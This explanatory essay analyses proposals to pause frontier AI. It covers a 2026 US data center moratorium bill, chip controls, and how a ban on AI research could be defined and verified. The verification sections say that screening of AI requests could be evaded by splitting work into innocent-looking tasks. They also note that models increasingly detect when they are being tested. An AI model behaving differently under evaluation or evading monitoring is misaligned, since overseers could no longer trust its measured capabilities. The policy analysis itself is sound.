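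Readers proposed another case, the naval treaties that limited battleships between the world wars. After the treaties lapsed, the United States built warships at an enormous rate. Heninger found figures that seemed to show an overhang for the American navy but for hardly any other. The data were unreliable, in places apparently wrong by a factor of ten, and a naval historian who joined the discussion argued that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. The burst of nuclear tests in 1961 and 1962 is weak evidence for a similar reason, since it reflects how hard governments were trying more than how fast weapons improved.

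Heninger suggests several reasons for the lack of examples. Governments often extend temporary bans or replace them with permanent restrictions, investors and skilled people leave, and a halt reduces demand for the inputs that would otherwise pile up. The first reason limits what the search can show, because if governments rarely lift a ban completely, there are few cases of what happens when they do.

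The point about demand matters most for AI. *Against argument from overhang risk*, written in August 2023, argues that a pause in large training runs would cut investment in chips, factories and research, so developers could not go straight to where they would have been without the pause. AI Impacts adds that developers learn from each run how to do the next. A developer who had skipped several sizes of training run would probably waste some of the extra compute.

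One reader of that essay calculated that after a three-year pause, developers could afford a training run with about 32,000 times more effective compute (64 × 64 × 8), if hardware and algorithms each improved fourfold a year and spending doubled every year. This assumes that the pause would slow none of the three, which was the point in dispute. But the reader also observed that people would still want chips to run existing models, and that objection has become stronger since. Epoch AI reports that companies' capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year and that most of the world's AI compute lies outside the leading laboratories. A halt to frontier training would not remove those other buyers, though it might make them more cautious, because some unmeasured share of today's spending is a bet on better models.

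## What would a freeze on data centers or chips do to frontier AI?

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which Senator Sanders introduced on March 25, 2026, would stop the construction of AI data centers nationwide and ban most exports of the machines that go into them. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, which has the same operative sections, in June 2026. The sponsors call the bill "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026), so it is fair to ask whether it would slow frontier AI, as well as what it would do for electricity bills.

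### What the bill would stop

A site counts as an AI data center if its operators use it to develop or run AI models "at scale". It also counts, whatever its use, if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either liquid cooling or racks that can each take 20 kilowatts. An ordinary rack of servers draws perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts, while a rack of Nvidia's recent AI chips draws more than 100 and needs liquid cooling. This physical test therefore identifies AI data centers much better than New York's 50-megawatt threshold.

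The test would still cover some other computing, because the bill has no exemptions. El Capitan, the supercomputer on which American scientists simulate nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and has liquid cooling, so a successor would seem to be covered.

The "at scale" test is vaguer. The bill doesn't define the phrase, and it covers buildings that "are used" for AI, while a building under construction isn't in use yet. A court might read "are used" to include intended use. If it didn't, a developer could lawfully build a hall just under 20 megawatts. At the average efficiency of OpenAI's data centers at the end of 2025, such a hall could power computing capacity equal to about 18,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the hall would complete about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly three times the usual estimate of the computation used to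 train GPT-4.

Under the bill, construction may not "commence or proceed", so builders would have to stop work on half-finished campuses. New York's order, by contrast, spares projects whose applications were complete. The bill also forbids upgrading existing AI data centers. Without that ban, operators could keep increasing compute inside existing buildings by replacing old chips with newer ones, which do more work with the same electricity. OpenAI's power capacity grew about 9.5-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its computing capacity grew 17-fold, according to figures in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Adding racks would almost certainly count as an upgrade, but the bill leaves unclear whether an operator could replace a failed chip with a better one.

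Under the bill, the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance. The Texas pause gave officials none of these powers. But the bill sets no fine for unlawful building, so the government would probably have to ask a court to stop the work. The secretary would also have to publish quarterly reports on every AI data center, covering its water, energy, noise, wages and cooling chemicals, among other things. The list is only a minimum, but it leaves out the number of chips and the size of training runs, which someone would need to know to judge whether AI was slowing.

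### The export ban

Sanders's office presents the export ban as the answer to a global race. It would require the Commerce Department to block shipments of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI use to any country without laws comparable to those the bill would require in the United States. Probably no country has such laws today, since they would have to guarantee, among other things, union jobs at data centers.

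American chip companies could then not sell AI chips for new data centers at home or abroad. Enforcing both halves of the bill would come close to halting production of American-designed AI chips, though the bill does not mention a production halt. Factories in Taiwan make most of these chips, so the effect would depend heavily on how far the department applied the ban to chips that never enter the United States.

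A ban based on use is hard to enforce because the exporter has to know how the buyer will use the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total and more than Elon Musk's SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. The bill would extend restrictions to far more countries without adding inspectors abroad.

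### What would end the halt

Construction could resume only after Congress had passed laws requiring federal officials to approve AI products before release. The laws would also have to ensure that workers share in the gains from AI, partly through policies to prevent it from displacing them. They would have to bar new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills, harming the environment or taking subsidies, and give nearby communities the power to reject them.

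Only the review of products bears directly on dangerous AI, and it comes late, because a company can train a model and use it privately, for example to do AI research, without releasing it. The bill's findings quote Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others who want a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely, but the bill's conditions for lifting the moratorium don't include that consensus.

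The mismatch could make the halt longer or shorter. Congress might pass an excellent safety law, yet construction could stay frozen because of a dispute over union labor. Congress might also meet every condition in the bill without limiting training runs, and developers could then start adding chips again.

One of the new laws must also expressly end the moratorium. This avoids the problem in Texas, where Governor Abbott could decide for himself that his condition had been met. But a Congress can't bind its successors, so a later one could end the moratorium by passing a one-sentence law and ignore the other conditions. The export ban has no such provision and would remain in force against countries without comparable laws even after American construction resumed.

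### Chips already in use

The bill does not limit what operators do with existing data centers. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped Google-designed chips equivalent to another two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is more than OpenAI's entire fleet nine months earlier.

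Developers could also give a larger share of their chips to training. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users. Epoch AI found that the final training runs for released models took only 9.6 percent of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, and most of the rest went to experiments and other development. If those proportions still held, OpenAI could make its final runs about ten times larger by stopping all its other research, and about twenty times larger by also switching off ChatGPT.

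No company would go that far, because engineers need the experiments to learn how to do the large run, and customers' payments fund the chips. Microsoft also controls some of the chips that run OpenAI's models. Companies also differ in how much they could move. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on serving users, according to figures that Epoch AI collected, so it had proportionally less to take from its customers.

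A freeze might also shift chips from other users to frontier developers. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Musk's Colossus 1 data center in Memphis and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, while rental prices for AI chips rose about 30 percent. If supply stopped growing, the companies with the most money could keep outbidding universities, hospitals and smaller firms, so a bill aimed at frontier AI could hurt those users first.

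### How soon would training slow?

The delay depends mainly on whether the freeze stops work on unfinished sites. The largest AI data centers take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to build, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). *AI Data Center Build Advances at Full Speed* (Arnold, 2026) reports that builders were working on more than 23 gigawatts of capacity worldwide at the end of September 2025, about three quarters of it in the United States. A freeze on new projects alone would let builders finish projects like these, so capacity would keep growing for roughly two years.

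The federal bill would act much sooner than a freeze on new projects. Epoch AI assumes about 150 days between completing a data center's roof and switching on its first machines, so the bill would stop some capacity due within five months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana would open in January 2028. It could still open then under a freeze on new projects, but not under the federal bill.

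Developers could postpone the effect on their largest training runs by shifting computing power to them from other work. If those runs kept growing at the recent rate of fivefold a year, doubling a run's share of a fixed fleet would keep it on trend for about five months, and raising the share tenfold would do so for about 17. Adding these figures suggests that the largest runs would fall behind the trend roughly a few months to two years after enactment under the federal bill, and two to three and a half years after enactment under a freeze on new projects. The earlier dates are more plausible because the later ones assume that a company gives up nearly all its experiments.

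A construction freeze does not forbid better methods, but it might slow them. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measure capability by "time horizon", the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes half the time. They assume that new methods come from experiments, which need compute:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

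Here A is algorithmic efficiency, E is the compute used for experiments, β sets how quickly new improvements become harder to find, and λ sets how much extra compute helps. Both the methods and the training runs then depend on compute, and in the long run the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving the growth rate of compute also halves that of the time horizon.

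A complete freeze holds E constant. If we assume for simplicity that β is 1, efficiency then rises by the same absolute amount each year instead of by the same percentage. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that efficiency has been growing about 3.5-fold a year, or 12-fold over two years. With compute frozen, it would grow only about 3.5-fold in two years, so a two-year freeze would allow one year's progress in methods.

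Some evidence supports the model. Within two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, time horizon rose with training compute at a similar and fairly steady rate. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, partly because it covers only two families.

The effect of a freeze depends partly on whether research relies more on compute or on labor. Their main model leaves labor out, which rules out an AI that improves itself through software alone. By Epoch AI's measure, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month. If such agents can find better methods without many large experiments, progress could continue through a freeze. But the agents also run on chips, and would have to share a fixed supply with training and customers.

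### Three places to apply control

Governments could control AI hardware when companies build data centers, when factories make chips, or when operators use chips they already have. The federal bill acts mainly on data center construction. In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute examines what would preserve governments' ability to control chip production and use.

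| | Buildings | Chip production | Use of installed chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 86 sites hold about 44 percent of AI compute | A few factories make nearly all advanced chips | Five companies own 71 percent of AI compute |
| What a halt stops | New capacity in the country that acts | New capacity worldwide, if all producers comply | Chosen uses, such as large training runs |
| First effect on compute | Months to years | About three to six months | Almost immediate |
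| Main way to lose control | Developers build elsewhere | Chipmaking spreads to more countries | Chips escape tracking, or operators defeat the monitoring |

Large data centers are easy to find. Epoch AI locates them with satellite images and permits, and its *AI data centers* gives a count of 86 sites as of September 2026. By December 3, the database covered an estimated 46 percent of deployed AI compute, though Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives a range of 30 to 79 percent. A government with access to company records could find more, but its building rules apply only within its own borders.

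Barnett considers chip production the easiest of the three to monitor because advanced chips depend on a small number of factories, memory suppliers and makers of lithography machines, which print the circuits. New manufacturing methods have historically taken decades to mature, so a rival supply chain is unlikely to appear quickly. A production halt would also work faster than a freeze on new buildings. Epoch AI thinks chips take perhaps one or two quarters to go from sale to operation, so the world's stock would stop growing within about half a year. Barnett recommends selling chipmaking equipment only to countries likely to accept inspections later. The federal bill's export ban seems to exclude this equipment, because it covers hardware for running AI, not for making chips.

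Limiting the computing power that already exists requires control over installed chips. Ownership is concentrated, and Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But an authority that wants to stop training and let people keep using current models has to tell from outside whether chips are being used for training or for running those models. Barnett says the technology for this has to advance beyond prototypes and become robust against a hostile state. If nobody trusted it, governments could instead disconnect the chips while rival inspectors watched, but that would also end the chips' ordinary use. The proposed treaties' limits on the size of training runs depend on being able to tell training from ordinary use.

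Barnett's main concern about hardware is how many chips governments lose track of. Smuggled chips leave few records, states that expect a prohibition might stockpile chips, and armed forces may refuse to let foreigners into their data centers. Even honest governments would then struggle to convince each other that they had no hidden chips. The number of missing chips matters more than their share of the total, because Barnett says a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, while one percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would be 200,000 H100 equivalents.

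A construction freeze in one country could make this worse by sending chips to more places. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a one-year delay would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its life, so developers would have a strong reason to look abroad. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects announced in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, though many may never open. If American restrictions pushed chips into a dozen more countries, a later agreement would need those governments to cooperate too. The bill's export ban addresses this danger, so it matters more to slowing AI than its place at the end of the bill suggests.

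Barnett also proposes steps that would keep a later halt possible without stopping anything now. Governments could register existing chips, require new ones to report their location, and encourage small buyers to rent computing from large data centers instead of owning chips. These steps would cost much less than a construction freeze today.

### The case against the bill

Opponents most often mention China. Senator John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, agreed with Interior Secretary Doug Burgum that a moratorium would be waving a "surrender flag" (Daly 2026, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). But China is so far behind in hardware that a one-year freeze would not close the gap. It has about 11 percent of the world's AI compute, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's facility in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the computing capacity of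 Colossus 2, the world's largest data center.

But Chinese developers build capable models with fewer chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that, on its measure of cyber capabilities, the best model with downloadable weights came from the Chinese company Z.ai and was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The export ban would deny China American chips but would not stop it from making its own. The bill's findings quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as willing to slow down if others did too, but nothing in the bill ensures that others would. The objection is weak against a short freeze and much stronger against one that lasts for years.

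The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, objects that a moratorium would "limit internet capacity" and slow critical services, according to Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. The industry has an obvious interest in opposing the bill, which would leave existing services running and allow new data centers with ordinary, air-cooled servers. But companies increasingly use AI in ordinary services, and the bill's "at scale" test covers running models as well as developing them. The bill would therefore block a hospital network's new AI data center as well as OpenAI's, although blocking the hospital network's would do far less for safety.

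Many supporters of a moratorium care mainly about electricity bills and water. In November 2026, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the first Republican senator to call for a federal moratorium. His spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that it should last until Congress guarantees "no rate increases" (reproduced in VoteWiser's *Josh Hawley*). At a press conference on November 17, Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy prices, the grid and pollution (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026).

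A halt would stop the same buildings whatever its supporters wanted, but their motives would affect how it ended. Developers can offer to build their own power plants and pay for grid upgrades, and several have already promised to. That would give Hawley what he asked for, and a coalition that needed his vote could lose it before any AI safety law passed.

### The November ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters sided with limiting data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot contests, approving 27 measures against data centers and defeating 13 in favor of them (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a new review requirement for certain developments.

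Few of these measures were moratoria. The 27 included five full bans, twelve partial bans and three temporary halts, all in Maine and all for six months. Nine of the 40 results were non-binding. More than half of the contests were in Ohio, where a Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71 percent of residents favored a temporary ban on new data centers, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

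The results are strong evidence of opposition to data centers in places where the issue reached the ballot. Those places are not a random sample of the country, but the poll suggests that opposition extends well beyond them, at least in Ohio. The votes are much weaker evidence of support for slowing AI. Trapnell describes worries about water, electricity, land and noise, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasizes utility costs and pollution.

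Turning that opposition into a national halt would take many more votes in Congress. In Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), the economist Matt Hasan said that a coalition "demanding accountability" is not the same as one prepared to halt construction nationally. The House bill had not left committee by late August, according to LegiScan's *US HB9442* (2026). Both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and the sponsors would then have to reintroduce them.

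## Could a halt to frontier AI research be defined and verified?

A freeze on data centers or chips leaves researchers free to look for better methods, which can greatly reduce the hardware needed. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares two models released within half a year of each other. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B in 30.84 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which performed as well or better, in 2.79 million hours on H800s, a weaker version of the same chip. Some people doubt DeepSeek's figures, and two models can't establish a rate of progress. But if the gap is anything like elevenfold, a halt that doesn't cover research on methods could soon lose its effect.

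To restrict research, drafters must define the forbidden work in terms that researchers can follow and inspectors can apply. Someone must also be able to detect when a laboratory violates the restriction.

### Which research to forbid

Article VIII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* attempts a detailed definition. It restricts new ways of training general-purpose AI that would "significantly" raise capabilities toward superintelligence or "dramatically" reduce the compute needed. It also restricts methods for training outside monitored facilities, advances in making AI chips, and designs for faster or more efficient chips. Efficient chips are a concern because a data center that draws less power is easier to hide. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, stays legal if it does not advance general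 abilities. An international office would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they must prevent.

The scope of the prohibition depends heavily on the words "significantly" and "dramatically". The commentary on the article is much broader, extending the prohibition to all research that might make AI more capable or cheaper to train. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested common changes to the design and training of language models one at a time and found that most cut the required compute by less than half. Developers could probably keep making such small gains under the article's wording, but a graduate student who tried a slightly better training procedure could be breaking the law under the commentary's.

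Some techniques would be hard to classify under either wording. FlashAttention, from 2022, reorders part of a language model's calculation so that the chip spends less time moving data in and out of memory. The result is the same, and the number of operations hardly changes. An engineer could fairly call this ordinary software optimization, yet it lets a developer train a larger model on the same chips in the same time. Whether it reduces "computational resources" depends on whether they are measured in operations or in hours of chip time.

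Safety research overlaps with capability research too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. But a method that draws out a strong model's full ability with weak supervision is also a better way to train models.

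Coding assistants are also hard to classify. They are a specific application, like diagnostic tools, but coding is also much of what AI research requires. Scher suggests that a treaty might limit computer code to 5 percent of the data used in training. That would make it harder to build both an automated AI researcher and an assistant for a bank's programmers. Graphics cards present a similar problem, since a better card for video games can also be better at training small models.

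In all these cases someone has to predict where a piece of work will lead, as reviewers did under the gain-of-function pause. The draft treaty partly avoids this by suggesting a list of approved methods. Inspectors would check that medium-sized training runs used only those methods, and the use of any other method would be evidence of restricted research. Comparing code with a list is much easier than forecasting. However, new safety techniques would also be off the list until someone approved them, and the list would not help with small experiments that no inspector sees.

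### How much compute does a discovery need?

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to measure how far a limit on compute would also limit research. He listed 36 methods that Meta and DeepSeek had used to pretrain Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. For each method, he estimated the total FLOP and the hardware speed used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it. Nine of the 36 needed almost no computation because they were more efficient versions of the same calculation, which engineers can test without training a whole model.

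About half of the methods would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100s. About half would also have been possible under a cap on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. The transformer needed far less. Its inventors trained every model in their 2017 paper on one machine with eight older chips, which together were less than a tenth as fast as a single H100.

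Eight H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would complete 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the GPT-2 level, in under four days. Scher thinks a cluster of that size is effectively undetectable. It would also be legal under the draft treaty, which lets people keep up to 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored facilities and requires no approval for training runs below 10²² FLOP. An inspector who found the cluster would still have to show what its owner had used it for.

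Barnett's figures could be too low or too high. Published papers leave out most failed experiments, so the researchers used more compute than he counted. But they might have managed with less if compute had been scarce. He also looked only at pretraining, and only at models whose developers had published their methods.

The trend in his data may matter more than the average, because a halt has to stop future discoveries. The hardware used to develop new methods became about 2.1 times faster each year, and at that rate the median method in 2028 would use the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s. Inspectors have a much better chance of finding 1,000 chips than eight. But researchers may be using more chips partly because they have more, in which case many could go back to smaller experiments.

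Finding a method also takes less compute than confirming that it works. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the transformer's growing advantage over an older design to training runs of about 10²² FLOP, and estimated that at that scale it reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. That switch and one other change accounted for 88 percent of the efficiency gain they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and both mattered more in larger runs.

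The second change, which gave another 3.7-fold gain, corrected earlier advice on how to divide compute between a larger model and more training data. The advice was wrong partly because the original experiments were too small. A secret laboratory with eight chips could easily make the same kind of mistake. It might discard a valuable method because the gain looked trivial, or pursue one that stopped helping in larger models. To check, it would need a bigger cluster, which would be easier to detect.

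The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and frontier models have many thousands of times more, so the extrapolation is long. The comparison also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts) became a large part of frontier training. Still, Gundlach and Barnett can both be right. Inspectors would probably miss the invention of many new methods but would have a reasonable chance of noticing when someone tested one at scale.

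### How many people would inspectors have to follow?

Scher puts the number of researchers who matter to frontier AI at roughly tens of thousands, but the range behind this figure is very wide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts 2,708 named contributors to six leading models and raises the total to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish contributor lists. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. At the other extreme, David Luan, who led an Amazon AI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to build a frontier model.

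Regular interviews are practical if they only have to cover tens of thousands of researchers. Interviewing 30,000 researchers twice a year would take 300 officials, if each did 200 interviews a year. Interviewing ten million people that often would take 100,000 officials.

The draft treaty would have American and Chinese officials conduct the interviews, perhaps with someone from the researcher's own government present. Officials could also monitor where former frontier researchers work. The draft mentions the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent from 1994, which helped keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs. A halt would put many AI researchers out of work, so offering them other jobs might help as much as interviewing them.

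*The Closing Window* points out that researchers could move to a country that refuses to cooperate. But a government would find it hard to recruit many leading researchers for a secret program without rivals noticing. A bigger problem is that a register of today's experts would leave out newcomers. He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, was a biophysicist, so a register of fertility doctors would have missed him.

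### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher catalogues 28 mechanisms that could help governments verify limits on AI research, grouped by what they target and listed in rough order of priority. Five are not verification in the usual sense but would still make a breach less likely.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, search warrants, sting operations |
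| Declared high-risk organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, advance review of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what people ask models to do |
| Non-proliferation | 3 | Securing algorithms, preventing AI systems that can do AI research |

Scher lists whistleblowers first among the ways to detect a covert project. An engineer in a hidden government laboratory who wanted to report it would need a safe channel, a reason to take the risk and probably a way out of the country. The draft treaty offers anonymous reporting and asylum for the whole family, and it cancels any confidentiality agreement that would prevent the report. As a precedent for rewards, Scher cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.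 But a government running a secret AI program would not be paying penalties, so other countries would have to fund the reward. Even with these protections and a reward, the engineer might not be willing to report. The scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans did not alert anyone who could have stopped him.

Inspectors need to follow up on tips about possible violations. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site at short notice, and the host can't refuse, though no country has ever used this right. The draft AI treaty is weaker because its executive council must agree to each inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so on a plain reading, either could block an inspection of its own sites.

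Companies such as OpenAI would have to declare that they do frontier AI research and accept full-time, on-site auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors can examine valves and radiation readings, but auditors at an AI company would have to understand unfinished ideas and a huge amount of code, much of it secret.

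METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tested part of this arrangement in 2026. Its staff worked inside Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it did so to protect information that could speed up other developers.

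METR was there by invitation to measure the pace of research. A treaty auditor would have legal powers but would still face the problem of secrecy. American officials would not want a Chinese auditor to see Anthropic's best methods, and Chinese officials would have little reason to trust a report whose evidence they could not read. Scher prefers automated code review, in which an AI system reads everything and reports only possible violations. Both governments would then have to trust that system and be sure the company had shown it all the code.

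Auditors could also test finished models, since an unexplained jump in capability would suggest a violation. Such tests are becoming less reliable. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the capabilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure. Scher adds that models increasingly detect when they are being tested.

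**Declared chips.** A hidden laboratory that finds a better method will eventually want to use it in a large training run, and under the draft treaty most large clusters would be monitored. Anyone training on them would have to submit their code to reviewers, who would look for unfamiliar methods that could advance frontier AI and ask where they came from. Scher gives no direct precedent for this check, though cloud companies already offer tools that detect unauthorized cryptocurrency mining. The review can't catch a government with a large secret data center. Better training data would also be hard to spot, because carefully chosen text doesn't look forbidden.

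**Non-proliferation.** Companies could keep their existing algorithms and data secret, so that a covert project would have to start from public knowledge, perhaps several months behind the frontier. The US Atomic Energy Act set a precedent by making information about nuclear weapon design secret as soon as someone produces it. But a weapons program also needs uranium or plutonium, while an algorithmic secret may be a few sentences an employee can remember. Even perfect secrecy would only delay a rival who could rediscover the idea.

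Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and is unsure how well governments could verify a research halt. Anthropic writes that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". Whistleblowers, interviews and signed statements from employees could be ready fairly soon, but many checks on chips still need years of engineering or at least a serious research effort.

### Would a criminal ban do most of the work?

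Verification would be easier if few people wanted to break the rules. Scher expects that making frontier AI research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to about 1 to 10 percent of its earlier level. Most researchers and companies obey the law, investors would leave, and the work would carry a stigma.

He calls the figure "speculative" and offers very little support for it, citing research on deterrence in general but no calculation or comparable ban. Among the cases with measurements, the limit on stem cell funding reduced American research by 35 to 40 percent at most, but it carried no prison terms and left privately funded research legal. A criminal ban would presumably reduce research more, but any estimate of how much more would be a guess.

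The range also covers very different situations. If 30,000 people worked on frontier AI before the ban, 1 percent of their effort would equal 300 full-time researchers and 10 percent would equal 3,000. Scattered hobbyists working at night might achieve little even with the larger amount. A single government program with 300 good researchers and plenty of chips could achieve a great deal, and the government would not prosecute them for work it had ordered.

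### When AI systems do the research

Counting researchers makes less sense if AI systems do much of their work. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that engineers added to the company's main codebase. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). People still chose OpenAI's research priorities.

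Some of these measures are less impressive than they sound. OpenAI runs 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for each human workday in its research organization, but this counts running time, not discoveries (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*). In November OpenAI reported that agents finished, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents also failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks involving running models, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

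The best outside estimate comes from METR, which concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, Bot Mutiny reports. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies regularly track figures such as how researchers spend their time and how research spending is split between labor and capital, such as computers. A verification body could ask for the same data, because a company with few researchers and a very large computing bill might be hiding automated research.

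Automation also weakens the case for letting people keep running existing models, which the draft treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that those models did not obviously seem capable of advancing superintelligence just by running, but that view is hard to defend now.

Running a model is much harder to control than training one. *The Closing Window* notes that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on only a few. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and no government could prove that it had deleted every copy. A secret project that used such models would also employ fewer people, so fewer could reveal it.

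Anthropic's study of weak models supervising strong ones suggests how small such a project could be. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. A group of Claude agents closed 97 percent of it in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models, which Gundlach's work would lead one to expect. Automated researchers can produce many ideas with little compute, but someone still has to test them in large runs, which are easier to detect.

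Automating research would help inspectors in some ways. A company can record every request made to an AI agent and everything the agent does, but it can't record a scientist's thoughts. Monitoring software also raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Scher suggests screening the requests and answers on monitored chips for signs of forbidden research, much as companies already screen for other prohibited uses. However, a determined user could disguise the work, perhaps by splitting it into many innocent-looking programming tasks, and the screening would not cover private clusters.

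### Free speech, academic freedom and surveillance

The draft treaty counts teaching and publishing among the ways of assisting prohibited research, which raises a free speech problem. American courts have never fully settled how far the government can restrict such speech. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether this kind of nuclear secrecy violates the First Amendment.

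The United States treated encryption software as a weapon under its export rules until 1996. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, though the government can still regulate it for strong enough reasons. A ban on publishing AI methods would therefore probably face a serious constitutional challenge. A ban on running certain experiments would be easier to defend, because it restricts what people do with computers instead of what they say. People could still share their ideas under such a ban.

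Uncertainty about which research is banned might harm universities as much as the ban itself. The treaty's research office could change the definition of restricted research, so a doctoral student's project might become illegal in its third year. Some students and supervisors would avoid anything close to the restricted areas, including useful safety work. Scher proposes letting researchers register their plans in advance and get a quick, partly automated answer, which would protect people who broke the rules by accident. But the reviewers would have the same difficulty predicting results, and they would have more reason to fear approving something dangerous than rejecting something useful.

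Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They hope the limits would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that they might have to be fairly broad within it. They justify the limits by the danger of superintelligence, so someone who considers that danger remote has little reason to accept them.

The most practical objection to verifying a halt is the surveillance it would require. Scher's catalogue includes monitoring software on researchers' work devices, offices where they can't bring their phones, and automated screening of what people ask AI models. He warns that governments could misuse such tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. His main safeguard is to have software do the first review and show a human only the suspicious cases. That limits how much officials read, but a government that controls the software can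 change what counts as suspicious.

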